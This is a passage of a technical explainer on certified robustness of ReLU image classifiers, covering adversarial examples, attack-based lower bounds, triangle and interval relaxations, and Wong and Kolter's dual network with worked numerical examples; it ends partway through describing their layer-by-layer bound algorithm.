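# Certified robustness of ReLU networks by convex outer approximation: guaranteed loss bounds and their cost in training time

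## What do certified defences promise that tested defences do not?

Certified robustness is a proof that no change to a given input below a stated size can alter the class a classifier predicts. Interest in such proofs grew after researchers found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image make accurate neural networks misclassify it, and that many defences against such changes failed once somebody designed a better attack. Wong and Kolter set out one influential way to obtain the proof in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2018). Their method encloses every output the network could produce on slightly altered inputs in a convex set, then checks the worst point of that set. Training a network to pass this check takes far more computing time than ordinary training.

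### ReLU classifiers and standard training

A ReLU network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies the function max(0, t), the rectified linear unit or ReLU, to every number in the result. With z₁ = x for the input, the rule is

ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ,  zᵢ = max(0, ẑᵢ).

A unit with a positive value passes it on unchanged (the unit is "on"), and a unit with a negative value passes on zero (the unit is "off"). The last layer has no ReLU. It outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

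The margin against a wrong class is the true class's score minus the wrong class's score. If an image of a panda scores 4.1 for "panda" and 3.2 for "gibbon", the margin against "gibbon" is 0.9. The prediction is correct if every margin is positive and wrong if any margin is negative.

Training needs a smoother measure of error than right or wrong, usually the cross-entropy loss. This equals log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ)), where mⱼ is the margin against wrong class j. With a single wrong class, a margin of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.34, and a margin of −0.9 gives about 1.24. The loss depends on the scores only through the margins and falls whenever a margin rises. If the loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), every margin is positive.

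Standard training adjusts the weights θ to minimise the average loss over a set of labelled examples. Stochastic gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers that loss. The objective includes the loss on the training images but does not explicitly constrain the loss on nearby images.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation ball

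*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images with an imperceptible, deliberately chosen change that alters a network's prediction. Other networks, including those with a different number of layers or different training data, often misclassified the same altered images.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause is the way small changes add up in high dimensions. If every coordinate of x in a linear score w·x shifts by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of coordinates. The rise therefore grows with n, even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. A 32 by 32 colour photograph, as in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, has 3,072 coordinates, so at ε = 8/255 the score can move by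 about 96 times the average size of a weight. In one experiment, such a shift with ε = 0.25 raised the error of a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks, they replaced w with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The resulting attack, the fast gradient sign method, requires one gradient computation.

An attacker may choose any input x′ in the perturbation ball around x, which contains every x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. The ball is a box because distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm). Pixel values usually come in 256 levels, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so ε = 8/255 lets each colour value of each pixel move by up to eight levels, a change that a person would seldom notice. Even if only whole levels are allowed, the ball around a CIFAR-10 image can contain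 up to 17³⁰⁷² images, roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, which is too many to test individually.

Standard training offers no protection at this radius. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, a CIFAR-10 network with standard training correctly classifies 94.78% of unperturbed test images but 0.00% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

The ball is an imperfect convention because it treats every image inside it as deserving the original label. A small human study in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) suggests that the label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, so perfect robustness over the whole ball would be the wrong target for some images. The convention remains in use because it gives the precise statement that a proof needs.

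### The worst-case loss and why it is hard to compute

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated robust training as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here L is the loss, y the true class and δ the perturbation. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, the highest loss of any input in the ball. If it is below log 2 for an example, no perturbation in the ball changes that example's classification, regardless of the attack method.

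The inner maximum is hard to compute. Once the on/off state of every ReLU is known, the network is a linear function of its input, and finding the lowest margin among the inputs that share this pattern is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only 300 ReLUs each, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. This was feasible because the solver never had to consider the on and off cases separately for most of the ReLUs.

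Katz and colleagues also argued that no shortcut works in general, by showing how to write the logic puzzle 3-SAT as a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. Each variable becomes an input that should be 0 or 1, and a negated variable becomes 1 − x. One ReLU per clause computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), which is 1 if at least one of the three terms q is 1, and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values. The sum can equal the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to decide which outputs a network can reach would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and computer scientists know of no polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

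Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in the original proof. The component meant to keep inputs close to 0 or 1 also allowed other values, so they replaced it with one that computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also proved that the problem stays hard for networks with just one layer. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves hardness for networks with a single input and layers at most four units wide. For these networks, deciding whether a bad input exists is NP-complete, and deciding that none exists, which a certificate requires, is coNP-complete. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, adding a little random noise to every weight does not remove the difficulty.

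These theorems all concern worst-case networks. Soltanalian states that the result does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and exact verifiers settle many practical cases by branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases where a ReLU is on or off. Their running time can still grow exponentially with the size of the network. Training would require computing the inner maximum again for every example at every step, and Wong and Kolter judged exact methods far too slow for that.

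### A lower bound from attacks, an upper bound from enclosures

Since the exact maximum is out of reach, practical methods put something else in its place. An attack supplies one candidate. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point of the ball and repeats the step

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL)),

where α is a small step size and Π moves any coordinate that has left the ball back to its edge. The loss at the final point is a loss that some allowed input really produces, so the worst-case loss is at least that large. Adversarial training runs PGD on each batch and then updates the weights on the perturbed images instead of the originals. It therefore minimises a lower bound on the quantity of interest.

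Mądry and colleagues had reason to trust this lower bound. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much worse inputs, but conceded that isolated points with far higher loss might exist. In their 2017 CIFAR-10 results, measured accuracy fell as the attack got stronger. Their network classified 87.3% of unperturbed images correctly. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Each of these figures is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and the attacks provide no lower bound.

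A floor requires an error in the opposite direction. Suppose a computation produces a set that contains every output the network can reach from the ball, along with some outputs it cannot reach. The lowest margin anywhere in that larger set cannot exceed the lowest margin that a real input produces. Because the loss rises as margins fall, inserting these pessimistic margins into the loss formula gives a number that the worst-case loss cannot exceed. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, writes the two substitutes as bounds on either side of the same quantity:

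loss at the attacked input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss at the pessimistic margins.

Suppose there is one rival class and the lowest margin in the ball is 0.4, though nobody knows this. PGD finds an input with margin 0.7 and loss 0.40, while the true worst-case loss is 0.51. The attack alone does not rule out a margin of −2 elsewhere in the ball. An enclosure that gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the margin guarantees that the loss is at most 0.64, and because the margin bound is positive, it also proves that the example is robust. A looser enclosure might give a lower bound of −0.3, which would not prove robustness even though the network is robust on this example.

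A successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust. A convex outer approximation can prove robustness, though a network may still be robust when the proof fails. Certified training minimises the approximation's upper bound on the worst-case loss, so the proof tends to succeed for the finished network.

### The broken defences of 2016 to 2018

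The gap between a failed attack and a proof matters because, as events between 2016 and 2018 suggested, known attacks are not reliably close to the worst case. Wong and Kolter described the period as an arms race. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities, appeared to stop adversarial examples until the attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) overcame it. Methods for detecting adversarial inputs also did poorly.

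*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed, but did not prove, robustness against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which left PGD without a useful direction to follow but did not remove the adversarial examples.

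Some defences, for instance, passed the image through a processing step g that barely changed it but had no usable derivative. Athalye and colleagues ran g as normal in the forward direction and treated it as the identity function when computing gradients, which was accurate enough for the attack to work. Against defences that randomised the input or the network, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits that each paper had set for itself. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six and to 55% for the seventh. (Several of the proposals also included adversarial training; these figures are for the new component alone.)

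A careful test can give an accuracy figure that lasts for years, but there is no way to tell in advance which figures will last. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the nine defences audited, and it kept 47% accuracy, close to what its developers had reported. The method has continued to hold up. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench in April 2026 was an adversarially trained network with 73.71% accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255, and no known attack had lowered that figure. A modified version of the same network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification lowered this to 73.10%. Several defences published in 2019 and 2020 are near the bottom of the list, with less than 2% accuracy under attack.

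Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, whereas a defender has to show that every attack fails. They left two ICLR papers out of their audit because those papers included proofs. Wong and Kolter concluded that a network meant for high-stakes use should have a guarantee that holds even when the attacker knows everything about it. Their 2018 network for handwritten digits had a provable test error of less than 5.8% against any perturbation with ε = 0.1. The task was easy by the standards of image recognition and the radius was modest, but the bound covers attacks that nobody had yet invented, unlike accuracy measured under attack.

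Convex enclosures are one of three main routes to a certificate, alongside randomised smoothing and Lipschitz-constrained networks. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. Because it estimates the vote from random samples, its certificate holds only with high probability. Lipschitz-constrained networks limit how far the scores can move per unit of change in the input, so a prediction is certified if its score leads the others by a large enough margin. De Palma notes that both work best when the perturbation is measured by its Euclidean length rather than by the largest change to any single pixel value.

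## How can every reachable activation be enclosed in a convex set?

### The adversarial polytope

The set to enclose contains every vector of class scores that the network can output for inputs in the perturbation ball. Wong and Kolter call it the adversarial polytope:

Z_ε(x) = { f_θ(x + Δ) : ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε }.

An example is robust if every margin is positive at every point of this set. Without ReLUs this would be easy to check, because a linear map turns the box of inputs into a convex shape with flat sides, and the lowest margin over such a shape occurs at a corner. ReLUs can make the set non-convex. For example, if one input x between −1 and 1 feeds two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), positive inputs give the points (x, 0) and negative inputs give (0, −x), so the reachable set is L-shaped. A convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, but this set contains (1, 0)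 and (0, 1) without containing their midpoint, (½, ½).

*Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) shows that the reachable set of a ReLU layer is in general a union of polyhedra, one for each on/off pattern of the units, so "polytope" is a slightly loose name for it. *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* (2020) notes that pushing such a set through further layers is inefficient, and replaces the set with convex approximations after each layer.

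The ideal replacement would be the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the polytope. It would lose no accuracy, because a margin is a linear function of the scores. The margin at a mixture of several points is never below the lowest margin among those points, so adding the points between reachable ones leaves the minimum unchanged, and anyone who could compute the hull could find the exact minimum margin. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also notes that finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than verifying the network exactly. Most methods therefore enclose small parts of the network, typically one ReLU at a time, and combine the results.

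### The triangle relaxation

Let ẑ be a unit's value before its ReLU and z its value afterwards, and suppose that activation bounds ℓ ≤ ẑ ≤ u hold over the whole ball. There are three cases:

- If u ≤ 0, the unit is off for every input in the ball, and z = 0.
- If ℓ ≥ 0, the unit is on for every input in the ball, and z = ẑ.
- If ℓ < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and no single linear equation describes it.

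The graph of an unstable unit runs flat from (ℓ, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). Joining its two ends with a straight line gives a triangle, whose three edges are the inequalities

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ ẑ,  z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

The two lower edges are valid bounds because max(0, ẑ) is at least 0 and at least ẑ. The upper edge lies on the line through (ℓ, 0) and (u, u), which has slope u/(u − ℓ). The ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above this line between those points. No smaller convex set contains the graph, because any convex set that does must also contain the triangle's three corners and therefore the whole triangle. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, prove this as a special case of a result that also covers other activation functions.

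Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used the three inequalities inside an exact solver, where they let the search discard many combinations of on and off units at once. Wong and Kolter used the same triangle without an exact search, and computed ℓ and u differently. Verification software still relies on the triangle. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) both keep its upper edge but replace the two lower edges with one line, z ≥ αẑ, where α can be any number between 0 and 1. This line never rises above the ReLU, so the bound remains valid, and one line is easier to carry through many layers than two.

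All the error in this scheme comes from unstable units. At ẑ = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to −uℓ/(u − ℓ), which is its greatest height above the graph. With ℓ = −2 and u = 2 the excess is 1. With ℓ = −0.1 and u = 2 it is only about 0.095, so a barely unstable unit adds little error. At a small enough ε there may be no unstable units. The network is then linear over the ball, the adversarial polytope is convex, and the enclosure matches it exactly. As ε grows, more units become unstable and the triangles get larger, so the enclosure loosens, as Wong and Kolter found.

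### Why a positive minimum is a proof

Put the triangles together with the linear layers and the result is a set of conditions on every value in the network. The convex outer approximation consists of all final scores for which some choice of intermediate values meets every condition. To show that it contains the adversarial polytope, follow any real input x′ in the ball through the network. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, sets out the argument as an induction over layers:

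1. The input x′ meets the condition on the inputs, because it lies in the ball.
2. If the values entering a linear layer meet all conditions so far, the values leaving it do too, because the relaxation keeps the layer's equation unchanged.
3. Each of those values lies between its ℓ and u, since the activation bounds hold for every input in the ball. The pair (ẑ, max(0, ẑ)) is then a point on the ReLU graph, and the triangle contains the graph.
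4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 up to the last layer shows that the true scores for x′ belong to the enclosure.

This works for every x′, so the enclosure contains the whole adversarial polytope, and a positive lowest margin over it proves that the rival class cannot win. Zhao gives the general rule that a relaxation may add unreachable activations but must never exclude a reachable one. The proof therefore depends on step 3 being correct. If ℓ were too high or u too low for even one unit, the conditions could exclude a reachable activation, and a positive lowest margin would no longer rule out a win by the rival class.

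Finding the lowest margin over the enclosure is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. For a true class y and a rival class j, Wong and Kolter minimise

(ẑₖ)_y − (ẑₖ)_j

over all values z and ẑ in the network, subject to these constraints:

- x − ε ≤ z₁ ≤ x + ε for every input coordinate;
- ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ for every linear layer;
- z = 0 for every unit that is always off, and z = ẑ for every unit that is always on;
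- z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and (u − ℓ)z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ) for every unstable unit.

The weights, ℓ and u are fixed numbers here, so every constraint is linear in the variables. The exact problem is the same except that it has the equation z = max(0, ẑ) in place of the triangle constraints in the last line of the list. With that equation, an exact solver must consider the on and off cases of a ReLU separately, which the linear program doesn't need to do. A classifier with ten classes needs nine linear programs per example, one for each rival class.

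### Interval arithmetic

A cheaper enclosure gives each unit its own lower and upper limit and nothing else. Geometrically this is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, states the rule for a linear layer by separating the weights by sign. If the values entering the layer lie between l and h, the limits for unit j are

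ℓⱼ = bⱼ + Σ (positive weights × l) + Σ (negative weights × h),
uⱼ = bⱼ + Σ (positive weights × h) + Σ (negative weights × l).

A negative weight turns a high input into a low output, so the lower and upper limits swap. Applying the ReLU to both limits turns the interval [ℓ, u] into [max(0, ℓ), max(0, u)].

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write the linear rule in terms of the interval's centre μ and radius r:

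μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. This gives the same limits with two matrix multiplications instead of four. It also makes the growth of the intervals easy to see. A unit with 100 inputs and weights of ±0.1 has a radius ten times that of its inputs, whatever the signs of the weights. A ReLU can narrow an interval but never widen it. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) uses these two facts to explain why deleting weights tightens the bounds, which in turn lowers the upper edges of the triangles.

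Interval limits are sound but often far from tight, because they treat quantities that move together as if they were independent. *InTAct* (2025), which applies intervals to networks that learn a series of tasks, gives the simplest example, in which x lies in [0, 1] and interval arithmetic places x − x in [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0. The same happens whenever two units depend on the same input. The box gives the range of each unit but not which values can occur together, so it contains the corner where every unit takes its worst value, even if no input produces those values. The box also drops the link between a unit's ẑ and its z, so it permits any z up to the upper limit whatever the value of ẑ, whereas the triangle permits a large z only when ẑ is large.

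The interval rule loses precision at each linear layer because the layer turns the incoming box into a slanted shape, which the rule then encloses in a larger box. This error is known as the wrapping effect.

One such loss is easy to avoid. Suppose the true class scores 2h and its rival scores h, where h is a hidden unit between 0 and 1. The margin is 2h − h = h, which cannot be negative, but bounding the scores separately, by [0, 2] and [0, 1], gives a lower bound of −1. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the subtraction with the last linear layer and bound each margin directly.

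### A worked example

Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], which is a perturbation ball of radius 1 around the origin. The network has two hidden units,

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the margin against its only rival class is 3.5 − (z₁ + z₂). The lowest margin depends on how large z₁ + z₂ can become.

If both units are on, the sum is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. If both are off, the sum is 0. The exact largest sum is therefore 2, and the exact lowest margin is 1.5.

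**Triangle relaxation.** Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ range over [−2, 2], so both units are unstable with ℓ = −2 and u = 2. The upper edges of their triangles are

z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2,  z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2.

Adding the two inequalities cancels x₂ and leaves z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The linear program reaches this value, for instance, at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where the triangles allow both units to equal 1.5. The real network gives 1 for both at that input, so the minimising point is an activation the network cannot produce. The guaranteed margin is 0.5.

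With interval bounds, each unit lies in [0, 2], so the sum can be as large as 4 and the margin as low as −0.5. But the sum equals 4 only if x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both 2, which requires x₁ = 2, outside the ball.

| Method | Largest sum allowed | Lowest margin | Highest loss | Proves robustness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | 1.5 | 0.20 | yes |
| Triangle relaxation | 3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | yes |
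| Intervals | 4 | −0.5 | 0.97 | no |

The triangle relaxation proves that the network is robust on this example, but the box does not. Both start from the same activation bounds, but the triangle relaxation's linear program also keeps the equations that tie both units to x₂, so changing x₂ to raise one unit's value lowers the limit on the other.

The bound from the triangles is still too high by 1, even though each triangle is the smallest convex set for its own unit. Salman and colleagues stress that combining the best relaxation of each separate ReLU generally does not give the best relaxation of the network. Two tighter inequalities are available here. Since x₁ ≤ 1 and 1 + x₂ is never negative, z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂, and z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ for the same reason. Adding them gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2, which is the exact bound. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* derives constraints of this kind by relaxing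 each ReLU together with the inputs that feed it, rather than as a function of ẑ alone, but the resulting set of constraints is more complicated.

Some of the looseness is harder to remove. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied functions of several inputs that are convex, piecewise linear and never decreasing, such as the maximum of two numbers. They proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no ReLU network can represent such functions in a way that the tightest relaxation of individual units analyses exactly. Relaxing several units jointly can be tighter. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) shows that joint relaxations are also inexact for some networks, but can become exact once the network is rewritten in an equivalent form.

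### Activation bounds for deeper layers

The example has one hidden layer, and its activation bounds take almost no computation. In the first layer, each input coordinate enters each unit only once and all coordinates vary independently, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range. For a unit with weights w and constant b, the range is w·x + b ± ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

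From the second layer onwards, the units' inputs are outputs of ReLUs, and their true joint range is no longer a box. Each unit's triangle depends on its bounds ℓ and u, so the bounds must be computed layer by layer. Ehlers first used interval arithmetic to bound every unit in the network and built the linear program from those bounds. He then used the program to minimise and maximise each unit's value in turn, which gave narrower bounds and thus a tighter program, and these steps could be repeated. He also included the property under test among the constraints. The bounds then cover only inputs that would be counterexamples, which is enough when the aim is to show that none exist.

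Errors in early bounds carry forward. Add a third unit to the example, in a second hidden layer:

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 2.5).

The true sum z₁ + z₂ never exceeds 2, so the value before the ReLU lies between −2.5 and −0.5, and the unit is off for every input. With those exact bounds, the relaxation would set z₃ = 0. The linear program for the first layer allows a sum of 3, which gives the range [−2.5, 0.5], so the relaxation treats the unit as unstable and z₃ can reach 0.5. Interval arithmetic alone gives [−2.5, 1.5], so z₃ can reach 1.5.

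Solving a linear program at the end repairs only part of the damage. Suppose one takes the interval bounds for the third unit and then maximises z₃ with the full program. The constraints on the first layer still keep z₁ + z₂ at 3 or less, but the upper edge of the third triangle now comes from u = 1.5:

z₃ ≤ 1.5(z₁ + z₂)/4 ≤ 1.125.

That is more than twice the 0.5 that the better bounds allow, although the program and the network are otherwise the same. If the next layer multiplies z₃ by 4, the error is 4.5 instead of 2. Wong and Kolter say this gives the adversary too much "freedom", because loose bounds permit activations in later layers that no input could cause.

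Salman and colleagues note that the precision lost at every step of this recursion is a particular problem for very deep networks. The loss is most severe when only intervals are used. In a randomly initialised network with four hidden layers of 100 units, Wong and Kolter found that one output varied between 1.81 and 1.85 over a small ball of inputs, while layer-by-layer interval bounds gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47. Their convex enclosure stayed close to the true range.

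Getting good bounds this way requires solving two linear programs for each unit, one for ℓ and one for u, and the programs get larger with the unit's depth. Salman and colleagues point out that practical networks can have millions of units. The programs within a layer can run in parallel, but each layer has to wait for the one before it, so the method is far too slow to use at every training step. Wong and Kolter avoided the solver by bounding each program through its dual.

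## How is the bound computed without solving a linear program?

A certificate requires only a provable lower bound on the margin, which is easier to find than the lowest margin itself. In the two-unit example, adding the upper edges of the two triangles proved that the margin is at least 0.5, without any search over inputs or activations.

Linear programming theory provides a general method for bounding the minimum from below. Each constraint is given a weight, which must not be negative if the constraint is an inequality, and the weighted constraints are added together. If every variable then cancels against the objective, the remaining constant is a lower bound on the minimum. Such weights are a feasible point of the dual problem, and weak duality is the theorem that every feasible point gives a valid bound. Poor weights therefore give a bound that is loose but still valid. The best weights,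 which a solver computes, give a bound equal to the minimum. Wong and Kolter showed that one backward pass through the network produces feasible weights, usually good ones, so no solver is needed.

### Deriving the dual network

Let c be the vector with 1 for the true class, −1 for the rival class and 0 elsewhere, so that the margin is cᵀẑₖ. The weights are as follows:

- a vector νᵢ₊₁ for each layer's equation ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ, with entries of either sign;
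- for each unstable unit, a weight λ for the upper edge of its triangle, μ for the edge z ≥ 0 and τ for the edge z ≥ ẑ, none of them negative.

The final scores ẑₖ appear only in the margin and in the last equation, so they cancel if νₖ = −c. For an unstable unit, write ν̂ for its entry in Wᵢᵀνᵢ₊₁, the value that arrives from the layer above, and ν for its entry in νᵢ. Its z and its ẑ both cancel if

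(u − ℓ)λ − μ − τ = ν̂,  ν = uλ − τ.

(Wong and Kolter's appendix prints μ instead of τ in the second equation, a slip that does not change the theorem.)

If ν̂ is positive, setting λ = ν̂/(u − ℓ) and μ = τ = 0 satisfies the first equation, and the second then gives ν = ν̂·u/(u − ℓ). If ν̂ is negative, setting λ = 0 allows |ν̂| to be split between μ and τ in any proportion. If τ gets a share α, then ν = αν̂. No triangle is needed for units that are always on, where ν = ν̂, or always off, where ν = 0.

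Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1 collects these rules into a network that runs from the output to the input:

νₖ = −c,
ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀνᵢ₊₁,
ν = 0 for a unit that is always off,
ν = ν̂ for a unit that is always on,
ν = [ν̂]₊·u/(u − ℓ) − α[ν̂]₋ for an unstable unit, with any α between 0 and 1.

Here [ν̂]₊ is max(ν̂, 0) and [ν̂]₋ is max(−ν̂, 0).

This is the dual network, and it closely resembles backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in standard training. Both multiply by the transposed weights, layer by layer from the top. At each ReLU, backpropagation multiplies by 1 if the unit is on and by 0 if it is off. The dual network does the same for units whose state is fixed over the whole ball, and multiplies by a fraction for unstable units, whose state can change within the ball. If no unit is unstable, ν̂₁ is exactly the gradient of the margin with respect to the input, with its sign reversed.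 A positive ν̂ therefore means that raising the unit's output lowers the margin.

The constants left over after the cancellation form the bound:

J = −Σ νᵢ₊₁ᵀbᵢ − xᵀν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ ℓ[ν]₊,

where the last sum runs over the unstable units.

The first two terms come from the biases and the unperturbed example. Together they give the margin at x under a linear approximation of the network, and they equal the true margin if no unit is unstable. The third term is the most an attacker can lower the margin of this linear function. Shifting every input coordinate by ε in its worst direction lowers it by ε times the sum of the absolute sensitivities. Wong and Kolter note that a ball in another norm changes only this term, which then uses the dual of that norm. For a Euclidean ball, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of ν̂₁.

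The last term accounts for the unstable units. Since ℓ is negative, this term can only lower the bound, and a unit contributes to it only if its ν is positive, meaning that a higher output from the unit would reduce the margin. Such a unit lowers the bound by ν̂ times −uℓ/(u − ℓ), which is the greatest height of its triangle above the ReLU graph.

### The pass on the two-unit example

The example has x = (0, 0), ε = 1 and two unstable units with ℓ = −2 and u = 2, so the fraction u/(u − ℓ) is 0.5. Its only output is the margin, so c = 1. That output has weights (−1, −1) and constant 3.5. The subscripts of ν are layer numbers, starting with the input as layer 1.

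1. Start with ν₃ = −1.
2. Multiply by the output weights: ν̂₂ = (1, 1). Raising either unit lowers the margin.
3. Scale both unstable units: ν₂ = (0.5, 0.5).
4. Multiply by the transposed first-layer weights: ν̂₁ = (0.5 + 0.5, 0.5 − 0.5) = (1, 0).

The constant contributes 3.5, and the example itself contributes nothing because x is zero. The attacker's term is 1 × (1 + 0) = 1. Each unit adds a charge of −2 × 0.5 = −1. Hence

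J = 3.5 − 1 − 2 = 0.5,

which equals the optimum of the linear program. The zero in ν̂₁ is where the cancellation of x₂ shows up. For a classifier with ten classes, the nine vectors c can travel through the dual network together as the columns of a matrix.

### The free slopes

The pass in the example never used α because both units had a positive ν̂. When ν̂ is negative, a higher output helps the margin, so the worst case is the lowest output that the triangle allows. The weights μ and τ belong to the triangle's two lower edges, and mixing these edges in the proportion α gives the single lower bound z ≥ αẑ. This bound is the flat edge when α = 0 and the rising edge when α = 1.

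The choice of α can decide whether a proof succeeds. If the two hidden units stay the same but the margin becomes z₁ + z₂ + 0.5, the lowest margin is 0.5, reached at the origin, because neither unit can be negative. When both units use the same α, the dual network gives ν̂₂ = (−1, −1), ν₂ = (−α, −α) and ν̂₁ = (−2α, 0), so J = 0.5 − 2α. The bound is exact with α = 0, but it falls to −0.5 with α = 0.5 and to −1.5 with α = 1, although the network and the triangles are the same in all three cases.

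Wong and Kolter nevertheless fixed α = u/(u − ℓ), the fraction that applies to positive values. An unstable unit then multiplies ν̂ by the same number whether ν̂ is positive or negative, and a layer of ReLUs becomes multiplication by a diagonal matrix D with entries 0, 1 or u/(u − ℓ). This makes the entire pass linear in c, which makes it possible to reuse partial results. In the altered example, this choice gives a bound of −0.5, so the proof fails.

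On real networks, the fixed slope seems to loosen the bound less than the toy example suggests, at least when the network was trained on the bound. Wong and Kolter solved the linear program exactly for a handwritten-digit classifier and compared the optimum with J. The two were extremely close for a network trained on the bound, and further apart for networks with random weights or standard training. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, measured the largest ε that each method could certify. For a two-layer digit classifier with 1,024 units per layer, the average was 0.0308 with the fixed slope and 0.0339 with a method based on linear programming. The fixed slope took 156 milliseconds per image on one processor core, and the linear programs took 20.8 seconds.

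The alternative is to treat the slopes as parameters and raise J by gradient steps, keeping each α between 0 and 1. By Theorem 1, the highest J over all slopes is the optimum of the dual problem, so for given activation bounds this search can at best match the linear program's optimum. Salman and colleagues proved that a dual built from the exact ReLU equations instead of the triangles has the same optimum, so it cannot give a tighter bound.

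The activation bounds ℓ and u also come from passes with free slopes. *Fast and Complete* (2020) reports that bounds with optimised slopes can be tighter than those from a linear program whose ℓ and u came from unoptimised passes. This does not contradict the limit, because tighter activation bounds shrink the triangles and so change the linear program. The optimisation, run on graphics processors, was also one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program.

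### Building the activation bounds layer by layer

The formula so far assumes that we know ℓ and u, the lower and upper limits on each hidden unit's value before its ReLU. The same formula can compute them, because that value is the output of a shorter network. Setting c = 1 for that output gives ℓ, and setting c = −1 gives −u, a lower bound on the output's negative.

Starting a new backward pass for every layer would repeat most of the multiplications. With the fixed slope, however, each pass is a product of matrices, and that product can grow from the input end. Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1 does this:

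1. Compute the exact range of each unit in the first hidden layer by interval arithmetic. Store W₁ᵀ, the sensitivity of each unit to each input coordinate, along with b₁.
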